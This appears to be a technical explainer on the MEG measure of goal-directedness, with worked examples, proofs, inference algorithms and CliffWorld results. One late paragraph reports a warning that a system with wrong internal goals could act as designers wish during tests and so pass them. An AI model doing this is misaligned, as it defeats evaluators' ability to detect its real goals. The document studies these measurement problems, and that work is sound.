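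W_t(s) = ln Σ e^(βQ_t(s, a)), summing over the actions a

The soft-optimal policy is then

ln π_β(a given s) = βQ_t(s, a) − W_t(s)

MacDermott and colleagues define Q so that βQ_t is β times the utility at step t plus the average of W_(t+1) over the states that might come next. Put this into the line above and add up all the steps. The W_(t+1) from each step cancels the −W_(t+1) from the next one, on average, provided that π and π_β act in the same environment. Only the W from the very first step survives:

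E_π[ Σ ln π_β ] = β × E_π[U] − W(β)

Here W(β) is the average of W_1 over the starting states. It depends on the environment, the utility function and β, but not on what π does. For the 80/20 mouse it is ln(2 + ½) = 0.916, and 0.693 × 0.6 − 0.916 = −0.500, as before. The score is therefore

MEG_U(π) = max over β of [ β × E_π[U] − W(β) ] + Σ ln n

and the policy enters it only as E_π[U].

This can be put more simply. MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of the predictive accuracy, as β changes, is the expected utility of π minus that of π_β. The best predictor is therefore the one that earns as much as π does. Call that amount u. Applying the formula to the predictor itself, its expected log-probability is minus its own entropy, and it has the highest entropy of any policy that earns u. So

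MEG_U(π) = Σ ln n − (the highest entropy of any policy that earns u)

The score is the entropy that a policy must give up in order to earn u. A random policy gives up nothing. (When π is exactly optimal, β is infinite and the same result holds as a limit.)

A mouse that gets the cheese every time on the left and 60% of the time on the right scores 0.193 nats, the same as a mouse that gets it 80% of the time on both sides. The first mouse is more predictable, though. An observer who knew its habits would beat uniform guessing by 0.357 nats per trial. The goal accounts for 0.193 of this, and the other 0.164 comes from the difference between left and right, which the goal doesn't explain. The same split works for any policy. A mouse that always goes left is fully predictable, but the goal explains none of the 0.693 nats.

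Whether the two mice *should* score the same depends on why the second one does worse on the right. If it has a blocked nostril, it may want cheese just as much as the other mouse. If it prefers cheese from the left, an observer could include that preference in the utility function, which would raise its score.

In the three-button example, someone who always presses the middle button is perfectly consistent but earns only 3, compared with an average of 2.33 for random pressing. Their MEG score is 0.085 nats out of a possible 1.099. If the middle button were worth 3.9, the score would be 0.345, and if it were worth 4, the same as the best button, it would be 0.405. MEG therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes' values are, which Yudkowsky's formula ignores.

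The score also rises faster and faster as performance improves:

| Chance of getting the cheese | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEG (nats) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.082 | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.693 |

Raising the mouse's reliability from 50% to 60% adds 0.020 to the score, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.325. That last increase is nearly half of the maximum score, so a small amount of noise in an otherwise perfect policy lowers the score a lot.

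### How rare the performance is

This also connects MEG with optimisation power. Suppose a mouse that moves at random has 100 chances to get the cheese. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, limits its chance of succeeding 80 times or more to e^(−100 × 0.193) = e^(−19.3), about 4 in a billion. The actual chance is about 6 in 10 billion. The MEG score, 0.193, is the rate per trial at which the probability of such luck falls exponentially.

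That actual chance corresponds to 30.7 bits of optimisation power, or 0.307 bits per trial. As the number of trials grows, the per-trial figure falls towards 0.278 bits (0.193 nats). So for this mouse, MEG equals the long-run value per trial of Yudkowsky's formula, if the outcome is the whole record and the baseline is a random mouse. Scoring the whole record also avoids the problem of luck in a single trial.

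The match no longer holds when the environment is also random. If one lever pays out 60% of the time and another 40%, a mouse that always presses the better lever is following the only optimal policy, so it scores the maximum, 0.693. It expects 60 payouts in 100 presses, and a mouse that presses at random gets at least that many nearly 3% of the time. But the random mouse would press the better lever all 100 times with probability only 2^(−100). MEG leaves out luck that comes from the levers, as it should if the question is what the mouse is after, but someone who saw only the payouts would have much weaker evidence than the score suggests.

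### Doing badly on purpose

The family of predictors includes negative values of β, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.193 for goal-directedness toward cheese. The invariance result already implies this, since it allows a to be negative and therefore gives U and −U the same score. MacDermott and colleagues defend the choice because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the policy's performance is an accident, and a mouse that reliably avoids cheese isn't doing so by accident. Still, it is odd to say that such a mouse is directed toward cheese.

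For anyone who objects to giving a positive score to a policy that does worse than random, they offer a signed variant. It multiplies the score by the sign of the policy's expected utility minus that of the uniform policy, so the cheese-avoiding mouse scores −0.193. Changing the units of the utility function still doesn't affect the score, but reversing the function now reverses the score's sign. For simplicity, they use the unsigned version in the rest of their work.

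The choice between the signed and unsigned scores matters most when the goal is easy. Suppose a mouse faces ten doors, nine of which have cheese behind them. Its unsigned score is ln(10/9) = 0.105 if it always gets cheese, and ln 10 = 2.303, about 22 times as much, if it always picks the empty door. Read as strength of desire, these scores would imply that the mouse that never gets cheese is far keener on it. The signed variant fixes this by making that mouse's score negative. But it also gives a negative score, −0.044, to a mouse that gets cheese 80% of the time, because picking doors at random would get cheese 90% of the time. That mouse may just not care very much which door it picks.

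*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a signed measure. Random performance scores 0, the best performance that the agent's abilities allow scores 1, and anything worse than random scores below 0. A mouse that always follows its nose, which is right only 80% of the time, would score 1 on this measure but 0.193 on MEG, because MEG compares the mouse with chance and doesn't adjust for the accuracy of its nose.

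## When the utility function is unknown: how the set of candidates changes the score

An observer often suspects that a system is after something without knowing what. For this case MacDermott and colleagues replace the single utility function with a utility class. The observer scores the behaviour for every function in the class and keeps the highest score:

MEG_class(π) = max of MEG_U(π), over all U in the class

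*Unknown-utility MEG* searches over a set of candidate utility functions. The candidates share a causal influence diagram and differ only in how utility depends on the other variables, so the system's options and the random baseline stay fixed during the search. Each candidate gets its own best value of β, as before.

Observers can rarely list the candidate utility functions, but they can often name the features of the world that the system's utility might depend on. For *MEG toward target variables*, the observer names a target T, and the candidates are all functions that assign a number to each value of T.

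For the mouse, T has two values, cheese and no cheese, so a utility function over T is a pair of numbers. Rescaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change MEG, so the infinitely many pairs reduce to three cases: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. For the 80/20 mouse, preferring cheese scores 0.193 nats with β = ln 2, preferring no cheese scores the same with β = −ln 2, and indifference scores 0. The mouse's MEG toward T is the largest of these scores, 0.193 nats.

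Under the signed variant, a mouse that avoids cheese 80% of the time scored −0.193 for wanting cheese. The class now also includes wanting no cheese, for which the mouse scores +0.193. If a class contains the opposite of each of its members, the signed and unsigned variants have the same maximum.

Three outcomes already allow infinitely many candidate utility functions, because even with the worst outcome fixed at 0 and the best at 1, the third can have any value in between. The person who always presses the middle of three buttons scored only 0.085 when the buttons were worth 0, 3 and 4. Measured against all utility functions over the three outcomes, the same person scores ln 3 ≈ 1.099, the maximum, because one of those functions gives the middle button the highest value.

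The targets must include something the decision affects, or the score is 0. They may also include things the decision doesn't affect. Suppose a lamp lights up on the left or the right at random, and a mouse always goes to the lit side. The mouse scores 0 toward its final position alone, because it ends up on each side half the time, as a random mouse would. It scores 0.693 toward the position and the lamp together. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that take an instruction as part of their input. The score fully captures these agents' goal-directedness only if the targets include the instruction.

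### What a longer list does

A maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so adding candidates never lowers the score. The table shows this for four mice in the cheese example:

| Mouse | Toward the cheese | Toward its position | Toward both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always towards the cheese | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Towards it 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Gets it 100% on the left, 60% on the right | 0.193 | 0.082 | 0.357 |
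| Always left | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The mouse that does better on the left goes left 70% of the time overall, and this habit alone gives a score of 0.082. An observer who allows for both targets can assign it a utility function that combines cheese with a preference for the left, which predicts its choices better than either preference alone.

Describing a target more finely has the same effect. Any utility function over a coarse variable is also a utility function over the fine one, and it assigns equal utility to the fine values that the coarse variable groups together. The fine variable therefore scores at least as high.

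Changing how finely the observer describes the *decision* also changes the score, but for another reason. Suppose a mouse always walks to the cheese. The observer then replaces the option "right" with two options, "walk right" and "run right". A mouse choosing at random among the three options would go right two times in three, so getting the cheese on the left is now more surprising than before, and getting it on the right is less surprising. The score for wanting cheese rises from 0.693 to 0.752, although the mouse behaves as it did before.

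A longer list of candidates also makes random behavior look more goal-directed when the observer has only a short record. For a random mouse, the upward bias in the score after twenty trials doubles from 0.025 to about 0.05 nats per trial if the observer adds position to cheese as a target. A standard result in statistics is that, for a large number of trials N, this bias is roughly k/(2N), where k is the number of quantities the observer can adjust to fit the data. A model in which the mouse only wants cheese has one such quantity (β), and a model with a free preference on each side has two.

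### Every behaviour fits some goal

Every policy is optimal for some utility function, however aimless its behaviour looks. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this by giving a reward of 0 to every action the policy sometimes takes and −1 to every other action. The policy always gets the highest possible reward, so it is optimal. If it is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy.

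Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention an even simpler case in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If the reward is the same whatever happens, every policy is optimal.

MEG handles some of these cases well. A constant utility function predicts uniformly random behaviour, so it always scores 0. The 0-and-−1 reward also scores 0 for the 80/20 mouse, because the mouse sometimes makes each move and so gets 0 for both. A utility function gives a positive score only if it predicts the behaviour better than chance, even when the behaviour is optimal for it. But for any policy, there is a utility function that predicts it perfectly.

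The derivation is our own, although Cao and colleagues published its main step in a different context. Let the utility of taking action a in state s at step t be the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it:

U_t(s, a) = ln π(a given s)

Set β = 1 and work backwards from the last step. There is no future to consider there, so Q is just ln π, and W, the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over the actions, is the logarithm of a sum of probabilities:

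W(s) = ln Σ π(a given s) = ln 1 = 0

Since W is 0 in every state at the last step, the future adds nothing at the step before. Q there is again ln π and W is again 0, and so on back to the start. The soft-optimal policy is e^(Q − W), which is π at every step, so the prediction matches the policy exactly. (If π never takes some action, its logarithm is minus infinity. A very large negative number in its place makes the prediction as close to π as one likes.)

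A perfect prediction leaves only the surprise due to the policy's own randomness, so

MEG_U(π) = Σ ln n − H(π)

where H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy. No utility function can do better. For any prediction q, the average log-probability is −H(π) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from π, which is never negative. For every class, then,

MEG_class(π) = Σ ln n − H(π) − (the smallest divergence from π to any prediction the class can make)

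The first two terms together are an upper bound on the score, and this bound depends on the behaviour but not on the class of candidate goals. The last term is the part of the behaviour's regularity that no candidate goal explains.

For the 80/20 mouse the ceiling is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193. Wanting cheese reaches it, so no other goal can score higher. For the mouse that does better on the left, wanting cheese falls 0.164 short of the ceiling. The utility function ln π closes this gap. It assigns −∞ to missing the cheese on the left, and on the right it assigns −0.51 to a hit and −0.92 to a miss. No one would have proposed this goal before watching the mouse, though it is easy to write down from the mouse's observed behavior.

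If the class is wide enough to include ln π, the score therefore measures only how far the behaviour is from random. A music box that always plays the same 100-note tune, with eight possible notes at each step, scores 100 × ln 8 = 208 nats for the goal of playing that tune, 300 times the score of a mouse that always gets its cheese. Only a uniformly random policy is certain to score 0 for every class.

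### Leaving the system's own actions out

Any measure of this kind needs a way to exclude goals tailored to fit the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues do this by choosing target variables, such as the states of a Markov decision process, that leave out the system's actions. They also mention the alternative of penalising complex utility functions, which other measures use.

Cao and colleagues give the condition under which a reward that depends only on the state can make a given policy soft-optimal. Under such a reward, the system can prefer one action to another only because of where it leads. So there has to be a number v for each state such that, in every state, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is proportional to the difference between the average v of the states they lead to. On a grid of forty squares with four actions, the policy has 120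 independent ratios and there are only forty values of v to fit them, so most policies have no such reward.

For example, a watchman starts in a random one of eight rooms arranged in a ring, and at each step moves one room clockwise 90% of the time and one room anticlockwise otherwise. No reward for being in particular rooms makes this policy soft-optimal, because the room ahead would always have to be worth more than the room behind by the same amount, and the values can't keep rising all the way round the ring and return to where they started.

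The watchman's MEG is exactly 0 for every utility function that adds up values for the rooms he visits. Because he starts in a random room, he is equally likely to be in any room at any time, and so is a man who tosses a coin at every step to choose his direction. The two men therefore have the same expected utility, which is all the score depends on. The MEG would still be 0 if the watchman went clockwise every time.

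The watchman may well have a goal, such as keeping an eye on the whole building. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence from the chosen variables doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. An observer could give him credit by making the whole sequence of rooms the target, so that the class includes a preference for visiting them in clockwise order. But two successive rooms reveal which way he turned, so the sequence contains his actions, and a watchman with any other fixed habit, however erratic, would get the same credit.

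How well this remedy works therefore depends on how much the remaining variables reveal about the actions. In a grid without wind, a mouse's positions before and after a move usually show which way it went, so leaving out the action variable does little if the targets still include those positions.

Scoring a language model on its own text is the extreme case, because the text *is* the model's sequence of actions. Suppose a model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000 and always picks the one it rates most likely. A passage of 1,000 tokens then scores 1,000 × ln 50,000, or about 10,820 nats, whether it is a business plan or the same word repeated a thousand times. If the model instead samples its tokens with an entropy of 1 nat each, the score falls by 1,000 nats, but it still doesn't measure what the text is for. Scoring the model on something the text brings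 about, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests, would be more informative.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states (its internal activations) as input. This could help in choosing the variables, since the network may represent what it is pursuing. But a language model takes each token it writes as input, so its later hidden states contain a record of its actions, and a flexible enough class of utility functions could probably recover something close to ln π from them.

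### Goals on the way to other goals

Excluding the actions still leaves a long chain of possible targets between a move and its distant effects. A system that wants some final result usually has to bring about other things first, called its *instrumental goals*. An observer might expect MEG to be lower toward an instrumental goal than toward the final result, because the system wants the instrumental goal only as a means.

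This does happen in the one-step example. The mouse has to be on the left to get cheese on the left, so its position is a means to the cheese. But the mouse wants to be on the left on some trials and on the right on others. It scores 0 toward its position alone, and an observer who looked only at where it ended up would find no sign of a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the drop can't occur if the observer includes enough of the intermediate variables. Call them M. Suppose M screens the decisions D off from the target T, meaning that M blocks every path in the causal graph between D and T. Then

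MEG toward M ≥ MEG toward T

The proof translates each utility function over T into one over M. Take any U over T and define

V(m) = Σ P(T = t given M = m) × U(t), summing over the values t

V(m) is the utility the system can expect once M has taken the value m. Because M screens off the decisions, the probabilities P(T given M) are the same whatever the policy. Averaging V over the values of M that a policy produces therefore gives the policy's expected U:

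E_π[V] = E_π[U], for every policy π

If every policy has the same expected utility under V as under U, the most random policy at each level of expected utility is also the same, so U and V make the same predictions. Every prediction that a utility function over T can make is therefore available from some function over M, and the maximum over M is at least as high. (Partway through, the published proof prints this inclusion the wrong way round, which would reverse the theorem. Its opening sentence has the right version, and the argument supports that one.)

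The mouse's position doesn't satisfy the condition, because the cheese's side affects both the mouse's move and whether it gets the cheese, and that path doesn't pass through the mouse's position. Adding the cheese's side to M blocks the path. Together, the two variables give the 80/20 mouse a score of 0.193, the same score the cheese itself gives.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a mouse that starts in the middle of a row, with cheese at the far left or the far right, and moves twice. Before each move, it smells which way the cheese is. The utility depends on the final state, which is the positions of the mouse and the cheese after the second move. The final state blocks every path from the two moves to the utility, so the mouse must be at least as goal-directed toward the final state as toward the utility.

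To put numbers on this, suppose that there are five squares, that only two moves in the right direction reach the cheese, and that the mouse also knows which square it is on. We calculated the scores of three mice:

| Mouse | Toward getting the cheese | Toward the final state | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards the cheese both times | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Towards it 80% of the time at each move | 0.337 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
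| One step towards it, then back | 0.288 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

The two scores differ for the 80/20 mouse because of what it does after a mistake. If its first move is the wrong way, it can no longer reach the cheese, so a mouse that only wanted the cheese would have no preference between directions and would choose at random. The 80/20 mouse still goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A utility function over the final state can explain this by assigning higher utility to ending up closer to the cheese.

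The mouse that turns back never gets the cheese, and it scores 0.288 toward the cheese only because MEG also gives a positive score for reliable failure. It scores 0.693 toward the final state because the candidate utility functions include a preference for ending in the middle. That preference explains where the mouse finishes but not which side it visited on the way, so the score is still 0.693 below the ceiling.

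The theorem helps an observer who can't wait for distant results. If a system is goal-directed toward the state of the world next week, it is at least as goal-directed toward the state of the world tomorrow, as long as everything that affects next week's state does so through tomorrow's. MacDermott and colleagues call intermediate goals like tomorrow's state *pseudo-terminal*, because a system that pursues them as a means behaves just as if it wanted them for their own sake.

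The theorem holds only if the intermediate variables are complete. As the mouse's position shows, leaving one out can reduce the score to 0. The theorem also assumes that the observer searches all utility functions over M. A restricted class, such as the functions a small neural network can represent, might include U without including the corresponding V.

The theorem also makes it harder to identify a system's final goal, because scores never fall as the observer moves the target closer to the decision. The decisions themselves, together with whatever the system observed before making them, screen off everything that comes later. The score toward them is the ceiling, which any regular behaviour reaches, so the target with the highest score isn't a good guide to the final goal. An observer has to choose targets close enough to observe but far enough from the actions for a high score to be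 informative.

### This cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry

Rajcic and Søgaard object that there is no clear line between one goal and a slightly different one. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or mozzarella in particular. It might want to stop being hungry, or to prevent another mouse from eating the cheese. In their formulation, one goal consists of the propositions p₁ to pₙ and another adds one more, just as winning a tennis match by a certain margin adds a condition to winning it. They argue that an observer generally can't tell which of the two a system is directed toward without precise definitions of the goals, and that such definitions are impractical and may not carry over beyond toy examples.

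Some of these questions have answers if the observer puts the distinction into the target variable. Suppose a mouse chooses between three rooms, one with mozzarella, one with cheddar and one empty. The contents change places at random before every trial, and the mouse can smell what is where. One mouse always goes to the mozzarella, and another goes to either cheese with equal probability:

| Mouse | Wants any cheese | Wants mozzarella | Any utility over the rooms' contents |
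| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes to the mozzarella | 0.405 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Goes to either cheese at random | 0.405 | 0.059 | 0.405 |

The two mice look the same if the observer's only variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, but their scores differ if the variable is what the room contains. Wanting mozzarella predicts the fussy mouse's choices perfectly, but it predicts the other mouse's choices only slightly better than chance, and worse than wanting any cheese does.

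The comparison works because the mouse had a chance to choose cheddar. If the only cheese on offer is mozzarella, every possible outcome has the same utility under "wants cheese" as under "wants mozzarella". The two goals therefore make the same predictions and have the same score for every mouse, however long the observer watches. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) formalises this by grouping goals into *behaviour classes*, where two goals belong to the same class if they lead to the same choices in every situation that can arise. It shows that behaviour reveals exactly as much about the goal as about the class.

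Hunger is like this in the three-room example. Only the cheeses are edible, so the observer can't distinguish wanting cheese from wanting food. If the experimenter puts bread in the empty room, every choice leads to food. A mouse that only wants food would then choose at random, so every mouse scores 0 toward food. A mouse that wants cheese still avoids the bread and scores 0.405 toward cheese. The observer can therefore distinguish the two goals only by changing the environment.

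A similar result holds in reward inference. Cao and colleagues show that the ln π reward is one of many that lead to the same policy. For any choice of a value v(s) for each state, exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal and gives the states those values. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of −5 for moving into a doorway and +5 for standing in it on the next step. Without discounting, the two cancel and the mouse behaves as if neither existed. On a grid of forty squares with four actions, the reward consists of 160 numbers and the policy fixes 120 of them, so forty remain free.

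Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for continuous states. They then use least squares to select one of the many rewards that fit, but describe it as a representative of the set, not the expert's true reward. The ambiguity is no smaller for perfect agents. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even a policy that randomises over all the optimal actions determines the reward only up to transformations that leave the optimal actions unchanged.

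Observing the same goal in two environments can remove most of this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but face sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, unless no reward fits both. In the doorway example, the cost of 5 is attached to the action that led to the doorway in the original environment. If that action now leads somewhere else, the cost and the payment no longer cancel, and the made-up reward predicts different behaviour from the real one. The theorem assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly, knows how random the agents are, and knows that they have the same reward. An experimenter who adds bread has to assume that the bread hasn't changed what the mouse wants.

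So a score relative to a class can answer part of the objection by comparing the goals the observer lists, as long as the environment gives the system some reason to choose differently under each. *The Veto Variable* interprets MEG in much the same way, as showing that the pursuit of *some* objective in the class approximates the behaviour well, but not that any particular objective is the system's own. This is enough for some purposes. An observer who wants to know whether a mouse has any goal in the three rooms doesn't need to settle whether it is pursuing food or cheese, because the maximum is the same either way.

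The rest of the objection still stands, since the score can't capture a distinction that the observer left out. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether getting the legal rights to a piece of cheese would count as getting it. An observer could define separate targets for possession and ownership, but would first have to think of the difference and then find a trial in which the mouse got one without the other. Real goals have many such ambiguities, and nobody can run trials for all of them.

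The maximum is also biased towards narrow goals, because a finer target never lowers the score. In a gridworld experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a policy that was optimal for a large goal region scored higher toward a smaller region inside it, because it always went to the nearest squares. The bias is worse when the record is short. The mouse that doesn't mind which cheese it gets has a one-in-eight chance of going to the mozzarella three times in a row. An observer with only those three trials would score it at 3.30 nats for wanting mozzarella and 1.22 for wanting any cheese, and would wrongly conclude that it wants mozzarella.

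Goals that call for the same choices in every trial are a more serious problem when the system has a reason to make them agree. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong internal goals could behave exactly as its designers wish if doing so is useful to it. The intended goal would then score high in the tests, and a finer description of the target would not help. The experimenter would need a trial in which the two goals call for different choices and which the system does not recognise as a test.

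## Computing the score in Markov decision processes

The examples so far were small enough to work out by hand. In a longer task, the hard part is finding the soft-optimal policies, because the value of a move depends on what the system will do later. MacDermott and colleagues give two algorithms for MDPs, one for a known utility function and one that also searches for the utility function. Both assume that the system sees the full state before each move and that utility depends only on the states it passes through.

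### Planning backwards with a soft maximum

Ordinary value iteration finds an optimal policy by working backward from the last step. It gives each state the value of its best available action, then uses those values to judge the actions one step earlier. *Soft value iteration*, which comes from Ziebart's work, replaces the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. In the notation of the earlier derivation, it also works backward, computing βQ for each action from the utility at that step and the average W of the next states, then each state's W from the βQ of its actions.

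Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of five squares, with cheese on square 5, and has two moves. Its utility is 1 if it ends on the cheese and 0 otherwise. With β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, one pass gives:

| Square | Moves left | βQ for left | βQ for right | W | Chance of going right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.099 | 1.386 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 3 (start) | 2 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.792 | 67% |

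On square 4, a move to the right is worth ln 3 more than a move to the left, so the policy makes it three times as often. On square 2, the cheese is out of reach and the policy moves left or right with equal probability. W is still ln 2 there, because it also includes the entropy of the remaining moves. The mouse therefore goes right on its first move only twice as often as left, and it gets the cheese 2/3 × 3/4 = 50% of the time.

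Working backwards greatly reduces the calculation. Gleave and Toyer point out that solving for the policy directly would mean listing every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially. With four directions and 28 moves, there are about 72 quadrillion sequences of moves. Soft value iteration on a forty-square grid computes 40 × 4 × 28 = 4,480 values of Q over the same 28 moves.

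### Climbing to the best β

One pass of soft value iteration gives the soft-optimal policy for one value of β, and the known-utility algorithm searches for the β whose policy best predicts the system's behaviour. The slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to β is the system's expected utility minus the soft-optimal policy's. The algorithm therefore raises β if this difference is positive, lowers it if negative, and runs soft value iteration again.

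For example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time at each move gets it 64% of the time. At β = 0 the model gets the cheese 25% of the time, and the slope is 0.39. With a learning rate of 4 (the number that multiplies the slope), the first step takes β to 1.560. The model then gets the cheese 61.3% of the time, so the second step is much smaller and takes β to 1.667. The third takes it to 1.673. The exact value is 1.674, which gives the same score as earlier for this mouse, 0.337 nats.

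Gradient ascent can't get stuck on a minor peak here because the predictive accuracy is concave in β, meaning its slope never increases. Since the system's expected utility doesn't depend on β, this is equivalent to the model's expected utility never falling as β rises. MacDermott and colleagues state the concavity without a proof, but a short argument supports it. The accuracy is β × E_π[U] − W(β), and the first term is linear in β, so it's enough to show that W is convex. At the last step, W is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of multiples of β, which is convex. Each earlier step averages W over next states, adds another multiple of β and takes the soft maximum again. These operations all preserve convexity, so W is convex at the first step too.

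For a mouse that never misses, the model always earns a little less than the mouse, so β rises forever. The score still approaches a limit of ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and it is 1.366 at β = 5. In such cases the algorithm never reaches the exact score, but an observer can run it until the result is as close as they like.

Some problems don't need the algorithm at all. If the goal is simply reached or missed and chance plays no part in the environment, the score follows from the system's success rate p and a random policy's success rate q:

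MEG = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For this mouse p is 0.64 and q is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.337 again.

### Learning the utility function as well

When the utility function is unknown, the second algorithm represents it with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. At each round it runs soft value iteration for the current utility function, then adjusts β as before and θ along with it. The update for θ compares how the utilities change with θ along the system's path and along the model's path:

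update for θ = E_π[∇U] − E_model[∇U]

If the utility function is a table with one number per square, the update for each square is the average number of times the system visits it minus the average number of times the model does. If the mouse visits a corner more often than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the corner's utility, and the next model visits it more often. With a neural network, the algorithm backpropagates the same differences through the weights.

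(The exact derivative has an extra factor of β, which the published update omits. For positive β this only changes the size of the step, but for negative β the published update points the wrong way. The printed algorithm also adds the step for θ to β, which is presumably a misprint.)

With a table of utilities, the problem is still concave, since W is convex in the utilities for the same reason that it is convex in β. With a neural network, the problem is no longer concave, because the network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The accuracy can then have many separate peaks, and the one the algorithm climbs depends on the random initial weights.

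The algorithm therefore gives a lower bound on the score. Any θ and β it stops at define a soft-optimal policy for some utility function in the class, and MEG is the maximum over all such policies, so it can't be smaller than the value the algorithm finds. The result is also a lower bound on MEG toward the target variables, because a network may be unable to represent every function of them. If the observer estimates the expected utilities by sampling, the bound is only approximate, and sampling error can push the estimate above the true maximum.

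Gleave and Toyer note that inverse reinforcement learning loses its maximum-entropy justification when the reward is not linear in its parameters, although the method still seems to work well in practice. MEG avoids this problem because it uses the network only to search through the candidate utility functions.

### Bigger goals on CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 0.3 chance of blowing the agent one square further up than its action would take it. The reward is +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility score, the utility function was a neural network over the states with one hidden layer of 256 units.

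In one experiment they extended the goal to 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares along both the top row and the right-hand column, and scored an optimal policy for each version:

| Length of the goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score falls by 21 nats between the first row and the third, which is a factor of about a billion if the score is read as evidence in the usual way. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The unknown-utility score stays high because the network can learn a utility function that rewards only the nearest goal squares.

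The explanation doesn't cover why the score goes back up at length 4. For an optimal policy, the score depends on how many actions tie for best along the way, and a larger goal can break ties as well as create them. Suppose the five-square row has cheese at both ends, and the mouse gets a utility of 1 for each of its two moves that ends on cheese. Left and right are equally good first moves, so a mouse that goes left twice scores 0.693. If there is also cheese on square 2, the goal is larger, but going left twice becomes the only optimal policy and scores 1.386. Broken ties may also explain the rise on the grid.

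The first row also shows why the computed unknown-utility score is only a lower bound. The environment's reward is a function of the state, and a network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent any function on forty squares, so the true score should be at least 37.8. The runs averaged 34.3, at least 3.5 nats too low, and the larger spread suggests that the result depended heavily on the starting weights.

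### Clumsier policies on the same grid

The other experiment kept the environment's own reward and made the policies worse. An *ε-greedy* policy follows the optimal policy but takes a random action at a rate of ε:

| ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known-utility MEG | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
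| Unknown-utility MEG | 26.1 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the behaviour approaches random choice, as they should. The known-utility score is already surprisingly low at ε = 0.1, when one move in ten is random. For the one-square goal, it drops from 37.8 under a perfect policy to 2.4, while the unknown-utility score is still 26.1.

The gap is consistent with a score that depends only on expected utility. Beside a cliff, small slips lose a lot of reward, and one step on a cliff square cancels one step on the goal. An agent that spent equal time on both would average 0 per step, which is hardly better than the −1 for wandering on safe squares, and a very random policy can achieve that average. The network can replace the −10 with a utility that makes the cliff only slightly bad, and an agent that heads for the corner but sometimes slips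 onto the cliff still does well under that utility function.

I doubt this accounts for the whole drop. If the agent can stay on the goal square and collect +10 at every step, one random move in ten should reduce its utility only slightly once it gets there. Stopping the gradient ascent on β too early would also make the score too low. The expected utilities of the nine policies would help explain the drop, but MacDermott and colleagues report only the scores.

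The known-utility score rises slightly between ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.9. These policies may earn less than a random one, because they head along the cliff and take random steps too often to avoid falling in. The score is unsigned, so it counts doing worse than chance as goal-directedness too. A difference this small could also come from the optimiser.

The unknown-utility score is also far from perfect. If the agent has four moves to choose from, each move adds at most ln 4 = 1.386 nats, so a score of 37.8 needs at least 28 moves. An agent with ε = 0.1 makes its planned move 92.5% of the time, which limits its score to 1.04 nats per move, or 29 over 28 moves. The network's score of 26.1 is at most 90% of that limit. At ε = 0.5 the limit is at least 8.8, and the network's score of 2.9 is at most a third of it.

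One reason for the shortfall is probably how the measure models mistakes. An ε-greedy agent steps off a cliff as often as it makes any other wrong move, whereas a soft-optimal policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. No choice of β removes this difference.

### What the calculation costs

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on an ordinary laptop, but CliffWorld has only forty squares. They list two practical obstacles to computing the score for larger systems.

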